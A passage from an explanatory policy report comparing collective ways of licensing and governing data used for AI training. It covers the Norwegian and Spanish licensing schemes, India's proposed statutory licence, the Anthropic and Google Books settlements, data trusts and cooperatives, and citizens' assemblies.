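The permission is limited to publications whose rightsholders Kopinor represents, unless the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor to represent other rightsholders for this use. There is a separate dispute over whether the members' mandates, which many gave for photocopying, cover AI.

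Norway already had a licence of this type for reading. The National Library has digitised its entire book collection, and Kopinor's *Bookshelf agreement* lets the public in Norway read many copyrighted books online. If an author withdraws a novel from that website, readers lose access to it, but opting out of training does much less once the library has released a model. The training agreement lets the library offer its models to others under a modified open-source licence, and the library can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

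*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2025), a Norwegian study, found that adding books and newspapers to the training data tended to improve a model's performance across a range of Norwegian tasks, while adding fiction seemed to worsen it. The researchers suggest that such results could inform a payment scheme. But if the scheme paid strictly by contribution, novelists could be bound by a licence that paid them nothing. Article 12 wouldn't necessarily help them, because it requires a society to treat non-members like members, and member novelists would get nothing too.

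Norway had unusually good conditions for a deal. The buyer was a public library with a duty to preserve the national language, and Norwegian text is scarce enough for the newspapers to matter for training. A company that trains mostly on English has much less reason to sign a similar deal.

### Spain's withdrawn decree

On 19 November 2024, Spain's Ministry of Culture opened a consultation on a draft decree that would have let collecting societies license works for training general-purpose AI models, even when the owners hadn't individually authorised it. Owners could opt out, and the draft imposed transparency duties. The licences would have been non-exclusive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Culture opened consultation on draft Royal Decree*. Bustamante (2025), in *Draft royal decree regulating the granting of extended collective licences*, describes the decree as an attempt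 to balance technological development with the protection of rightsholders.

The consultation lasted three weeks. Organisations of authors, artists and other cultural workers campaigned against the decree under slogans such as "Not like this", and the ministry withdrew it for lack of consensus, according to the International Publishers Association's *Madrid withdraws the royal decree on AI licenses*. The European Writers' Council's *SPAIN* (2025) cites a survey in which half of the authors didn't want to license their work for AI at all.

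The survey figure is a serious problem for an extended licence. A society can reasonably guess that writers who never joined want to license their work if nearly all its members do. But if half its members don't, that guess will be wrong for about half of the writers outside it, who can protect themselves only by hearing about the scheme and opting out.

The plan also fitted badly with the opt-out rule for computational analysis in Article 4 of the same directive. If that rule covers the training of generative models, which many rightsholders dispute, a developer needs a licence only for works whose owners have objected. An extended licence that excluded those works would cover little that developers needed permission to use, while one that included them would override their owners' objections. Some owners may have objected only because they wanted to be paid, but they could join the society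 and tell it they would accept payment.

The ministry hasn't replaced the decree. In September 2026 the government told parliament that it was closely following the European Commission's work on possible new copyright rules for AI, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno afirma que está en "permanente contacto" con el sector cultural* (2026). A week later, Qué!'s *La regulación de la IA generativa se atasca en el Gobierno* (2026) described regulation as still stuck almost two years after the first attempt.

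### India's proposed statutory licence

A copyright owner can ordinarily refuse a developer for any reason, demand any price, and ask a court to stop unlicensed copying. Under a statutory licence, the legislature gives permission in advance on behalf of every owner, so an owner's refusal has no legal effect and she can sue only over unpaid royalties. American songwriters have been subject to a version of this since 1909. Once a songwriter has allowed the release of a recording of her song, anyone else may record a cover version and pay a rate that officials set.

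India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed such a licence for AI in a working paper dated 8 December 2025. Developers could train on all lawfully accessed copyrighted works "as a matter of right" and would owe statutory royalties, according to Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Convergence Now's *Is India About to Make AI Pay for Copyrighted Content?* explains that the royalties would fall due once a product became commercially viable, and that a new central body would collect them and pay creators and publishers. The body is provisionally named the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT).

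Storyboard18's *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI* reports that the committee behind the working paper considered voluntary and extended collective licences and judged both inadequate. A mandatory licence solves problems that they leave open, because developers wouldn't have to find rightsholders and no large rightsholder could hold out for a better deal. Small publishers would also have the same access to royalties as big ones, at least in theory.

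Under a mandatory licence, authors lose the power to refuse, which is the source of their bargaining power. CRCAT could argue for higher royalties, but it couldn't threaten to withhold a single book. Developers could probably use any published novel, since they can buy a copy, but presumably not an unpublished manuscript, because only the author has lawful access to it. A writer who objects on principle would receive a payment she didn't want, whereas she could opt out of a licence that followed Article 12.

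Delaying payment until a product is commercially viable also makes payment depend heavily on how "commercially viable" is defined. A developer that gives its model away, or loses money on it for years, might argue that it owes nothing yet.

The proposal isn't law. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*, an explainer written after March 2026, says that the Copyright Act of 1957 still governs AI training and that judges had reserved their decision in ANI v. OpenAI, a news agency's lawsuit over training. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, sat on the committee and dissented because it wanted developers to be able to train without paying unless the owner opted out.

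### The Anthropic book settlement

Even without new legislation, class actions bind people who never joined, because a court-approved settlement applies to every class member who hasn't opted out in time.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for downloading books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The court's fair use ruling of June 2025 left the claims over the pirated downloads for trial, and the parties settled that summer for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

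The settlement class consists of anyone who owns the right to reproduce a book on an agreed list of 482,460 works, or who transferred that right in exchange for royalties. To be on the list, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN. It also needed a US Copyright Office registration made within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These conditions excluded most of the roughly 7 million works Anthropic downloaded. Owners of unlisted books get no money but keep their right to sue. That right is worth much less for an unregistered book, because American law generally reserves statutory damages for works registered in time.

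The class members in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* did not elect their representatives. The court appointed the three author plaintiffs after finding that they would represent the others adequately. The class includes publishers, but the court noted in its opinion preliminarily approving the settlement that no publisher served as a representative.

Most owners had a chance to respond. The administrator sent notices that didn't bounce to 506,194 potential class members, covering 99.5% of the listed works. By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3%, far above the usual rate in class actions. Owners submitted only 350 valid opt-outs on time, covering 1,802 works.

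According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, one owner's opt-out removed the book from the settlement for all its owners. An author could therefore cost her publisher its payment, and vice versa. Owners who did nothing might still be paid if a co-owner filed a claim that confirmed their share. If nobody filed a claim, they received nothing and lost the right to sue, even if the notice had never reached them.

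The judge excused late opt-outs from the novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author. Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, said she couldn't understand the notice. She learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline and later had a stroke. Her nephew said he had never received a notice. The judge refused a late opt-out from the entertainment lawyer Donald Passman, who had received at least one notice and waited until June.

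### What each owner receives

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on a blog about publishing scams, includes the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of the payment per work. She subtracts about $122.5 million for lawyers' fees, expenses and awards to the representatives, then divides the remaining $1.378 billion by 440,490 claimed works to get $3,127 each.

If owners had claimed every listed work, the payment would have been $2,855 per work. Owners who claimed receive about $270 more per book because other owners stayed silent or opted out. Under an extended licence, the society would have to set money aside for silent owners and look for them.

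In the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement, authors and publishers split the payment for a book equally by default if their contract is still in force. Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* notes that either can claim a different share. An author would get about $1,560 from an equal split, or the whole payment if her rights have reverted to her. Educational books have no default split. If the owners can't agree, a court-appointed special master decides, and nobody can appeal the decision.

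Many authors resented sharing the money with publishers. Writer Beware calculated that the publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 listed titles, would collect about $21 million. Publishers can answer that they usually own the rights at issue, and that publishing contracts commonly split money from copyright lawsuits equally.

Payment has been slow. Three law firms and one class member had filed appeals by early September 2026, according to Writer Beware. The first instalment, about 70% of each award, was expected to go out in the week of 23 November, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund in September 2027.

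### A release for the past, with no licence for the future

The settlement releases only claims about what Anthropic did with the listed books before 25 August 2025. Owners can still sue over anything Anthropic did from that date on, and over model outputs from any date. The settlement doesn't license future training.

Some objectors asked for licensing schemes, source credits in Claude's answers, the deletion of models or an end to training on scanned books. The court overruled them because those requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, subject to its legal duties to preserve evidence. It stated that it had trained none of its commercially released language models on them.

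The $3,127 therefore compensates authors for piracy. It doesn't show that they agreed to training or give them a way to refuse it. Under the June 2025 ruling, Anthropic can buy a copy of a listed book, scan it and train on it without asking.

Opting out of the Anthropic settlement preserved an author's right to sue but didn't keep their books out of a model. About 100 authors who opted out have sued, according to MLex's *Anthropic, co-founders face new US copyright infringement suit from 100 authors*. Publishers Weekly's *Authors File New Lawsuit Against AI Companies Seeking More Money* reported that six others, including the journalist John Carreyrou, sued Anthropic and five other AI companies. Either group could win more than the settlement pays or end up with nothing.

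### Why a judge rejected the Google Books settlement

An earlier class settlement did try to license future uses. Google had scanned millions of library books when it agreed a deal in 2008 with American authors and publishers who had sued over the scanning. Google would have paid $60 to $300 for each book it had already scanned. It could also have kept scanning and sold online access to whole out-of-print books, with 63% of the revenue going to rightsholders. Owners who didn't want this would have had to say so.

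Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011, mainly because he found that it went far beyond the lawsuit, which concerned scanning and the display of short extracts. The settlement would have let Google sell entire books without the copyright owners' permission. Chin thought it wrong to make owners come forward to protect their rights after Google had copied their books without asking. He also thought Congress should decide what to do about books whose owners nobody can find.

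Chin also doubted that the people who negotiated the deal could speak for everyone it bound. Many academic authors, for example, cared more about giving readers free access than about earning money from old books. The deal would also have been unfair to Google's competitors, because only Google would have gained the right to sell unclaimed books. About 6,800 class members had opted out. Chin suggested that many of his concerns would disappear if the deal covered only owners who opted in.

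Chin ruled in 2013 that Google's scanning and short extracts were fair use, and an appeal court agreed in 2015. Authors who might have received $60 a book and a share of sales under the settlement got nothing from the lawsuit. But Google never gained the right to sell unclaimed books, which was the part of the settlement Chin had objected to most.

The Anthropic settlement avoids this problem by releasing only past claims. In approving it, the court noted that its payment per book was about ten times the most the Google deal had offered. An AI company seeking a licence from a whole class of authors for future training would face most of Judge Chin's objections to the Google deal, though his ruling doesn't bind other judges.

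### Paying people nobody can find

The four arrangements treat a silent owner quite differently:

| Arrangement | Can an outsider refuse? | What it permits | What a silent owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended licence under Article 12 | Yes, at any time | Future use | The same terms as members, if the society finds her |
| India's proposed licence | No | Future training on lawfully accessed works | A royalty through CRCAT |
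| Google Books settlement (rejected) | Yes, by coming forward | Future sale of whole out-of-print books | A share that a registry would have held for her |
| Anthropic settlement | Yes, until 9 February 2026 | Nothing in future | Nothing, unless a co-owner claimed |

Defenders of these arrangements point out that a rule requiring everyone's permission doesn't help an author whom nobody can find. Developers will either leave her work out or use it without paying. An extended licence at least earns her some money, and she can still object when she hears about it. It also lets a small country build a language model without risking a lawsuit from the heirs of a freelancer it couldn't trace.

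The Anthropic case shows that a thorough search can find most owners, at least of registered books. The administrator estimated its costs at about $15 million, or $31 per listed work, which is affordable when each work brings in about $3,000 but wouldn't be for a music track that brings in €1. Nobody filed a claim or a timely opt-out for roughly 40,000 listed works, and their missing or silent owners gave up their legal claims for no money.

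The objection is that silence isn't consent. A writer may say nothing because she agrees or because the email went to spam, and the collecting society can't tell which. The fact that only 350 authors opted out is poor evidence that the rest approved, because opting out meant giving up about $3,000 a book and paying for a lawsuit. The high claim rate mostly shows that people accept money for something that has already happened, as the British writers' survey suggested.

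Binding silent owners to a payment for past harm is easier to justify than binding them to a permission for future use, because they lose less. An author who missed the notice of the Anthropic settlement lost a claim that she would probably never have brought alone. The Google settlement would have taken away her control over future sales of her book, and a training licence would take away her control over whether models are trained on it. An easy opt-out narrows this difference only if she learns of the licence before training starts.

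All these arrangements also deal only with copyright. An extended licence could cover the words of the forum post about an illness and pay its writer a few cents, but it couldn't permit a developer to use the facts about her health. Data protection law covers those facts, and they are probably what she cares about.

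## The case for data trusts and data cooperatives

Data trusts and data cooperatives are meant for people like the writer of the forum post, who has no employer to strike against and no collecting society for her health data. Members pool their personal data, or their legal rights over it, and a trustee or an elected board deals with companies on their behalf. The arrangement could also cover location records, shopping histories or recorded speech.

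### A trustee for data rights

The best-known argument for data trusts comes from a lawyer and a computer scientist, Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). They argue that each disclosure of personal data looks trivial, but together the disclosures let strangers judge a person in ways she can't foresee. Laws such as the GDPR give her rights to see, move and erase her data, but using them takes time and expertise, and few people do. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations said they had never received an access request, although the right was more than 15 years old.

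A trustee could exercise those rights for thousands of people at once. Suppose 50,000 people with a hereditary illness want to help medical research but don't want their records used to train a chatbot.

1. They join a trust whose written terms allow medical research and rule out advertising and general-purpose AI.
2. Each member gives the trustee the power to exercise her data rights. The records themselves can stay with the hospital, the app or the forum.
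3. A company asks for access, and the trustee negotiates conditions such as secure storage and a ban on resale.
4. The trustee uses the right to data portability to send members' records to the company. If the company breaks the conditions, the trustee demands erasure.
5. A member who comes to dislike the terms moves her rights to another trust.

Trust law matters here because a trustee owes members undivided loyalty, whereas ordinary negligence law requires only reasonable care. She may draw a salary but may not otherwise profit from the trust or let her own interests conflict with the members'. If members sue, she has to show that she acted properly, and a court can enforce the trust.

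This duty disqualifies the platforms. The American law professor Jack Balkin proposed that online companies accept limited duties of loyalty towards their users. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that a company can't be loyal to its users while maximising the value of their data for its shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns money from the drugs she prescribes.

Delacroix and Lawrence want many competing trusts because people disagree about risk. Some trusts might seek the highest income, others might give data to public research, and a trust could require its trustees to consult members constantly. However, Delacroix and Lawrence would consider a law requiring every trust to share some kinds of health data, and they believe society can sometimes require people to contribute to a greater good. On that point, their position is less individualist than the term "bottom-up"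 suggests.

Their proposal also addresses data that concerns several people. A woman could place her genome in a family trust for the benefit of her children, and the trustee would have to consider their interests before letting a laboratory use it. This gives her relatives somewhere to raise concerns, which they don't have when she consents alone, but the trust doesn't settle what happens if her brother disagrees with her.

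### A credit union for data

In 2019, Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland, two researchers at MIT, proposed a different model, a data cooperative that works like a credit union, which is a bank that its depositors own and control. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises the proposal as a pool of data that members own and the cooperative curates and analyses for them. Hardjono and Pentland thought that existing credit unions could take on the job, since they already keep sensitive records for millions of people.

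In one design for a data cooperative, members' data stays under the cooperative's control. An outside researcher submits an algorithm, the cooperative checks and runs it, and the researcher gets back only a combined answer, such as the average commute of members in one district. AI training needs more than averages, but a related technique, federated learning, keeps data with its holders in a similar way. Each holder trains a copy of the model locally and sends back only the changes to its weights, which a coordinator combines. A cooperative could help train a model this way without handing over its records, but it would have no control over the finished model unless its contract gave it some.

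Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025), in *Data Cooperatives*, set the two forms side by side. Their comparison and the trust proposal give roughly this picture:

| | Data trust | Data cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the rights | Trustees, for the members' benefit | Members, while the cooperative manages the pool |
| Who decides | Trustees, under the trust's written terms | Members, usually with one vote each, and a board |
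| Duty | Undivided loyalty, which a court can enforce | A duty to act in members' interests, under the bylaws and cooperative law |
| Leaving | Moving one's rights to another trust | Resigning from the cooperative |

When an AI company makes an offer, a trustee reads the trust's terms and decides whether they allow it, while a cooperative can put the offer to its members, who might accept it by 11,000 votes to 9,000. Under the GDPR, that vote can't count as the consent of the 9,000, so the cooperative may hand over only the records of people who agree individually. A vote to refuse is easier to carry out, because the cooperative can decline to share any of the records it holds, including those of members who voted to accept.

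Not everything called a data trust meets the same definition. Mendonça and colleagues give the Mayo Clinic's Data Trust, which manages patient data for the American hospital group, as an example of a data trust. But patients there didn't pool their rights and appoint a trustee, so by the standard of Delacroix and Lawrence it is an internal data policy rather than a data trust.

### Whether data rights can go into a trust

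A legal report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded in 2019 that data can't be held in a legal trust because it isn't property, and preferred ordinary contracts or companies. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees hold rights, which needn't be rights to a physical thing. When a solicitor keeps clients' money in a bank account, for example, the solicitor holds a claim against the bank in trust for them. A trustee could similarly hold the claims that data protection law gives people against companies. This seems to answer the property objection well.

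The more serious obstacle is that the GDPR doesn't clearly let people hand those claims over. The article that lets groups like noyb sue on people's behalf leaves out access, portability and erasure, and a trustee needs those rights to have any power. Delacroix and Lawrence concede that transferring them would take new legislation. They think a member state could pass it without breaching EU law, because companies would owe the same duties, only to a better-organised person. Using contracts or companies instead of trusts, as the ODI prefers, would not avoid the problem.

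Even a trustee with full authority would find the rights narrower than the proposal needs:

- Portability covers only data that the person provided, and only if the company processes it under her consent or a contract.
- A company can sometimes refuse erasure by showing an overriding legitimate interest, and researchers can refuse if erasure would seriously impair their research.
- Companies have a month to answer a request for access. Delacroix and Lawrence imagine trusts getting answers by computer within milliseconds.

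The limit on portability matters most for AI, because a developer that relies on "legitimate interest" to train on forum posts doesn't have to offer portability to the people who wrote them. The writers can still object, so a trust's best option would be to object for all its members on the same day, if the law allowed it. That could remove their data from the next round of training, but it wouldn't get them a licence fee.

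Data trusts have more freedom in medical research, where the GDPR relaxes its requirement that consent be specific. The regulation's preamble lets people consent to a broad area of scientific study. A trust could therefore collect consent once for research on a hereditary illness and apply it to many projects. Although developers might disagree, few people would describe training a general chatbot as research of this kind.

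### The EU's rules for data intermediaries

The EU tried to create a market for neutral go-betweens with the Data Governance Act, a 2022 law that has applied since September 2023. It covers "data intermediation services", which connect people or companies that have data with others who want to use it, and it names data cooperatives as one type. A provider must notify a national authority before it starts, run the service through a separate legal entity and not use the data for its own ends. A provider that serves individuals must also act in their best interests.

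That last duty resembles a trustee's duty of loyalty. But the act regulates intermediaries without transferring anyone's rights to them. Its preamble states that people can't waive their GDPR rights, even when they belong to a cooperative.

The act also created "data altruism organisations", non-profits that collect data people donate for purposes such as health research. They can choose to register and use an official label. These organisations wouldn't help someone bargain over the price of her data.

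The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (November 2025) proposed loosening most of these rules by repealing the Data Governance Act and moving a shorter version of it into the Data Act. Voluntary registration would replace compulsory notification, and only registered companies could use the official label, according to *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

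The member states' draft of June 2026 gives the reasons. According to the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the rules are too strict for providers to find a sustainable way of making money, and compulsory regulation created needless costs in a young market. Under the draft:

- An intermediary could sell other services from the same legal entity, if it kept the two functionally separate.
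- Governments could fund intermediaries and altruism organisations, as long as these were legally separate from the state.
- Member states would no longer need national policies on data altruism, and the EU would drop its plans for a common rulebook and consent form.

Selling other services may well help an intermediary survive, but it also brings back the conflict of interest that Delacroix and Lawrence designed their trustee to avoid. An intermediary that sells AI tools has a reason to give its own product the easiest terms, and functional separation within one company is a weaker safeguard than a rule against the conflict. The digital rights network EDRi also warns, in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, that the 2022 act's system of trust could come to exist in name only.

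None of this is law yet, and the Data Governance Act remains in force until a new law passes. A draft report by two committees of the European Parliament contains new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Parliament can start negotiating with the member states once it agrees on its position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' version, and that Germany's objections were largely about cookie banners.

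### What happened to the pilots

In 2021 the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute surveyed 45 people who ran data trusts or similar projects, or worked on the subject, for *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*. The paper found that existing projects performed many of the functions of a data trust, but that performing all of them together, including negotiation for the group by independent trustees with a duty of loyalty, "remains a challenge". Most of the interest came from Europe and North America. The respondents were optimistic about trusts, as would be expected of people who work on them.

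The British pilots were called data trusts, but none of them left behind a working trust in which members of the public pooled their rights, so none could permit AI training on anyone's behalf. The ODI ran three pilots with the government's Office for AI, and they ended in early 2019. They looked at sharing data to fight the illegal wildlife trade, to cut food waste, and to manage energy use and parking in the London borough of Greenwich. In the wildlife pilot, officials hoped that shared images would help train software to recognise trafficked animals. All three were feasibility studies lasting a few months, mostly about organisations sharing data with one another.

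MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative founded in 2015, is closer to the theory of data cooperatives. People store health data in an account and decide study by study whether to share it. Their permission works as consent because the request is specific and comes before the study. Account holders can also become members and vote on how the cooperative runs, so its governance is collective even though each person consents individually. It pays no dividends, so people take part to support research. MIDATA's data has gone to medical studies, and no general-purpose model is known to have trained on it.

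Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, pooled the work records of ride-hailing and delivery drivers. Its app showed drivers their actual hourly earnings, which the platforms had little interest in showing them. The cooperative also planned to sell combined statistics to city transport agencies and share the profits. Members could see the benefit in their own work, which helps with recruitment. The product was statistical analysis, and there is no sign that an AI developer licensed the data to train a general model.

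Farmers have a similar reason to join, because tractors and milking robots send data to their manufacturers. In the Netherlands, the cooperative JoinData lets farmers grant and withdraw permission for particular companies to use data from their farms. In Texas, growers founded the Grower's Information Services Cooperative in 2012 to store and control their own records. These cooperatives also exist mainly to help farmers run their farms better and keep equipment makers from controlling their data, and neither is known to have sold data for training a general model. Some lists of data cooperatives are broad. *From Community Network to Community Data* (2025), for example, includes Farm Hack, which is better known as a community that shares designs for farm tools.

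Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has the clearest connection to AI. Since 2017, volunteers have read sentences aloud for its Common Voice project, and developers have used the recordings to train speech recognition models, including Meta's multilingual XLSR-53. The volunteers consented to donate their clips to the public domain, so anyone may train on them without paying or asking again, and no group can refuse later.

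In 2025 Mozilla moved the Common Voice downloads to a new platform, the Mozilla Data Collective, where the organisation that uploads a dataset sets the conditions for using it and can restrict training or charge for it. But the platform doesn't make anyone a trustee for the people whose voices are in the recordings, so whether they had a say depends on who uploaded the data. Older copies of Common Voice remain in the public domain whatever the new platform's terms.

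### Why few have grown large

Funding is part of the problem. Suppose a cooperative employs three people at $80,000 each and has no other costs. Using the earlier round figures for Reddit, a year's licence for one user's posts is worth about 60 cents, so the cooperative would need 400,000 members to cover the salaries, with nothing left to pay members. Health records are worth more than forum posts, but protecting them costs more too. A cooperative could charge its members instead, but they would be paying to prevent a harm they can't easily see.

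Growth also weakens the democracy that justifies a cooperative. Member engagement and control become harder to maintain as cooperatives grow, according to *From Community Network to Community Data*, and Mendonça and colleagues list coordination and engagement among the main challenges. In a cooperative of 200 drivers, a member's vote can affect the decision on a data sale, and she probably knows some of the board. In one with 400,000 members, if 2% voted, 4,001 people could decide for everyone.

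A pool of data can grow without democratic control by the people who contribute to it. UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, and researchers trained Delphi-2M, a model that predicts people's risk of disease, on records from about 400,000 of them. The volunteers gave broad consent to health research when they joined, and they can withdraw, but they don't elect the charity's board or vote on projects. Public and charitable funders paid for recruitment and data collection, so the charity never had to rely on licence fees from the volunteers' data.

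Supporters of data trusts want to change some of these conditions. Delacroix and Lawrence want laws that let trustees exercise people's rights, stronger rights to portability and erasure, and a mix of public and private money to start trusts. They also expect professional bodies or certification to supervise the trustees. Judging by UK Biobank, public funding looks the most useful of these, and the proposed EU rules would expressly allow such funding. A clear right to appoint a trustee would cost taxpayers little, but it wouldn't persuade people to join on its own.

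The quickest way for a trust to reach hundreds of thousands of members would be to enrol people by default and let them leave. The trustee's duty of loyalty would still protect them, perhaps better than a collecting society protects writers who never joined it. But the members would not have chosen the trustee, and Delacroix and Lawrence argued that a trust could reflect what its members wanted because people could choose among competing trusts.

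## The case for decisions by communities and citizens' assemblies

A data trust or cooperative is accountable to the people whose data it manages, but a model trained on that data also affects people who contributed nothing. If enough narrators license their recordings for a general speech model, a narrator who refused can still lose work to it. On one view, training is therefore a public question, like a town's water policy, that private choices cannot settle even when taken together.

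The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen makes this argument in detail in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). The paper is mainly about profiling and surveillance, but much of its reasoning also applies to AI training.

### Data from one person, used on another

According to Viljoen, companies collect data mainly to learn about groups. One customer's records help a company predict what similar people will do, and the company can then use those predictions on people who never gave it any data.

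In one of Viljoen's examples, a former gang member called Adam uploads photos of his tattoos to a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos to help identify other members. A company buys the website and trains recognition software for the police, who use it to detain Ben, a man with the same tattoo. The company has respected Adam's consent, since he agreed to share his photos and approves of the result, but Ben had no say in how the photos were used.

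Viljoen calls the link between Adam and the company "vertical" and the link between Adam and Ben "horizontal". Data law deals almost entirely with vertical links. Giving Adam more control or money wouldn't help Ben. Persuading Adam to withdraw wouldn't help Ben much either, because the software can learn from anyone else who uploads a photo of the same tattoo.

Viljoen's second example compares two organisations that record every household's water use. Watercorp is a private company that may sell what it learns to advertisers, insurers and employers. Waterorg is the public water authority of a drought-prone town and collects the data so that it can ration water fairly. If individual consent is the test, both are legitimate when households agree and illegitimate when they don't. For Viljoen, the important difference is that residents can influence Waterorg's goals through democratic institutions,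 and the constitution limits what it may do with the data. Residents have no such power over Watercorp. In Viljoen's view, Waterorg may therefore collect data even from a household that objects, as long as its institutions give proper weight to everyone's interests.

A resident called Cate fears that the rationing plan will hurt her. Withholding her data won't protect her, because Waterorg can estimate her consumption from data on similar households. If many people withheld theirs, the plan would become less accurate, and the poorest and driest districts would suffer most. Cate and her neighbours all have an interest in the data as a whole, so they need somewhere to debate it. Viljoen would still leave individuals some rights, including a right not to be singled out from aggregate data.

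An individualist could accept that the police wronged Ben and still disagree with Viljoen about the remedy. The law could restrict how the police use the software without giving anyone power over Adam's photos. That seems to be a good answer when the harm comes from one identifiable use. It works less well for the narrator, who loses work because of the ordinary, lawful sale of the speech model. Viljoen could add that a law restricting uses is itself a collective decision.

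Choosing which public should decide is harder. Waterorg serves a town with a known population, while a chatbot may learn from writers in a hundred countries and answer users in all of them. Viljoen lists this choice among the questions democratic governance must answer. The article suggests building on existing institutions such as libraries, statistical agencies and Barcelona's civic data trust, but these manage public data and don't approve the training of commercial models.

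### How a consent assembly would work

Kyi and colleagues propose choosing a small group by lottery to represent the public on each question. Their "consent assembly" is a version of the citizens' assembly, which Ireland has used on same-sex marriage and abortion. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 random people, then draw 30 to 200 members from those willing to take part, so that the panel matches the population in age, gender and similar characteristics. Kyi and colleagues would also balance the panel by attitudes to privacy.

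The members would decide about a purpose, such as training image generators, because a separate panel for every company would be impractical. They could agree, refuse or agree with conditions, such as a limit on how long companies keep the data. Only recommendations with at least 75% support would go forward, so a 60–40 vote in either direction would leave the existing rules in place. That would help developers if those rules already let them train without asking.

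Kyi and colleagues work through an imaginary case involving generative AI:

1. A start-up offers to pay several online platforms for images their users have uploaded, so that it can train a model.
2. The platforms intend to share images only from users who once agreed to "sharing data with third parties". Under public criticism, and unsure whether that agreement covers AI, they ask for a consent assembly.
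3. The national data protection authority surveys several thousand people. It draws members by lottery from those who have uploaded photos to the platforms and those who haven't, because people without accounts appear in other people's pictures.
4. The authority also runs a separate assembly of women and racialised people, given how AI systems have affected them.
5. Members question the start-up, the platforms, and independent legal and technical experts. They ask what the model could produce and what would prevent misuse, and those who know little about AI get extra sessions.
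6. The assembly refuses. Many members argue that users couldn't have foreseen generative AI when they agreed to the platforms' terms, so that consent doesn't count.
7. The companies can try again with images uploaded after users knew about generative AI. A new panel might then allow some kinds of image or website and not others.

Nobody has tried the system that Kyi and colleagues describe. They used speculative design, which means imagining a future system in enough detail to discuss it. An outside expert on citizens' assemblies checked the scenarios for realism, but the researchers wrote the ending themselves, so the fictional panel's refusal isn't evidence that a real panel would refuse.

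The scenario also leaves open what happens if the two assemblies disagree. Kyi and colleagues suggest that a subgroup's decision could apply to the people it represents. That might work for separate medical records, but a developer can't include the men in wedding photos and leave out the women without editing every picture.

A large citizens' assembly would cost far less than negotiating with a million musicians one by one, which would cost €5 million. Such an assembly has about 100 members, who meet for around 20 days. Paying each of them €150 a day (an assumed rate) would cost €300,000, plus staff and a venue. That would still be too much for a small dataset.

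### What the proposal needs

A panel's decision would have no legal force at first. Kyi and colleagues suggest recording decisions as codes of conduct under the GDPR, with a body to monitor compliance. Later, lawmakers could add assembly decisions to the legal grounds for processing personal data. They list other conditions too:

- A neutral organiser, such as a data protection authority or a privacy group, would have to run the assemblies, because companies would have reason to influence them.
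- Businesses would have to apply the results. Kyi and colleagues expect some to welcome simpler compliance, and to prefer a panel's conditional yes to losing the data of everyone who clicks "reject all".
- People would have to stop treating personal data as a purely individual matter and accept that a panel can represent them, as workers do with a union. This calls for open selection rules and a clear way to opt out.

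The researchers concede that a group decision fits poorly with the GDPR's requirement for specific consent. An assembly could instead choose the default setting and let each person change it. This more modest proposal is probably better. In Lawenda's study of website opt-outs, the software companies' default settings determined most of the outcome. If informed citizens chose the defaults instead, website owners could still decide for themselves.

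None of this would constrain a developer that could lawfully rely on "legitimate interest" and never ask a panel.

### People who didn't choose the panel

The obvious objection is that the panel would bind people who never chose it. Union members can vote out their leaders and a novelist can leave a collecting society, but the writer of the forum post about an illness can't dismiss a panel of strangers, which will have disbanded by the time she hears of its decision.

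An assembly is more like a jury than like the elected representatives and unions to which Kyi and colleagues compare it, because its members aren't elected. Defendants don't choose their jurors, and a verdict gets its authority from fair selection, careful attention to the evidence and a law that makes it binding. An assembly can have the first two, and its members spend days on a question that most people answer by clicking a banner. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, 75% of the policies that such panels proposed had the support of more than 90% of members. That makes deadlock unlikely, but it doesn't show that people outside the panels would agree. After the Irish assemblies, voters made the final decisions on same-sex marriage and abortion in referendums, but nobody will hold a referendum on each training dataset.

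Their other reply is that anyone who disagrees can opt out. But dissenters would first have to learn of the decision, so the weaknesses of online notices apply here too. Kyi and colleagues also disagree with Viljoen about opting out. Viljoen would let a legitimate public body collect data from people who object. Easy opt-outs protect dissenters but do little for Ben, since the developer can learn about him from everyone who stays in. If nobody can opt out, the panel can protect Ben, but only by overruling people like Adam. Supporters of public decisions have to choose whether to allow opt-outs, and the choice probably depends on the data. For example, few people would accept compulsory use of their medical records to train a chatbot, even after a fair vote.

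Random selection also leaves out small groups. If one person in a thousand has a particular condition, about nine in ten panels of 100 would have no member with it unless the organisers reserved a seat. People in such a group may have more reason to trust a decision made by their own community.

### Māori speech data and its guardians

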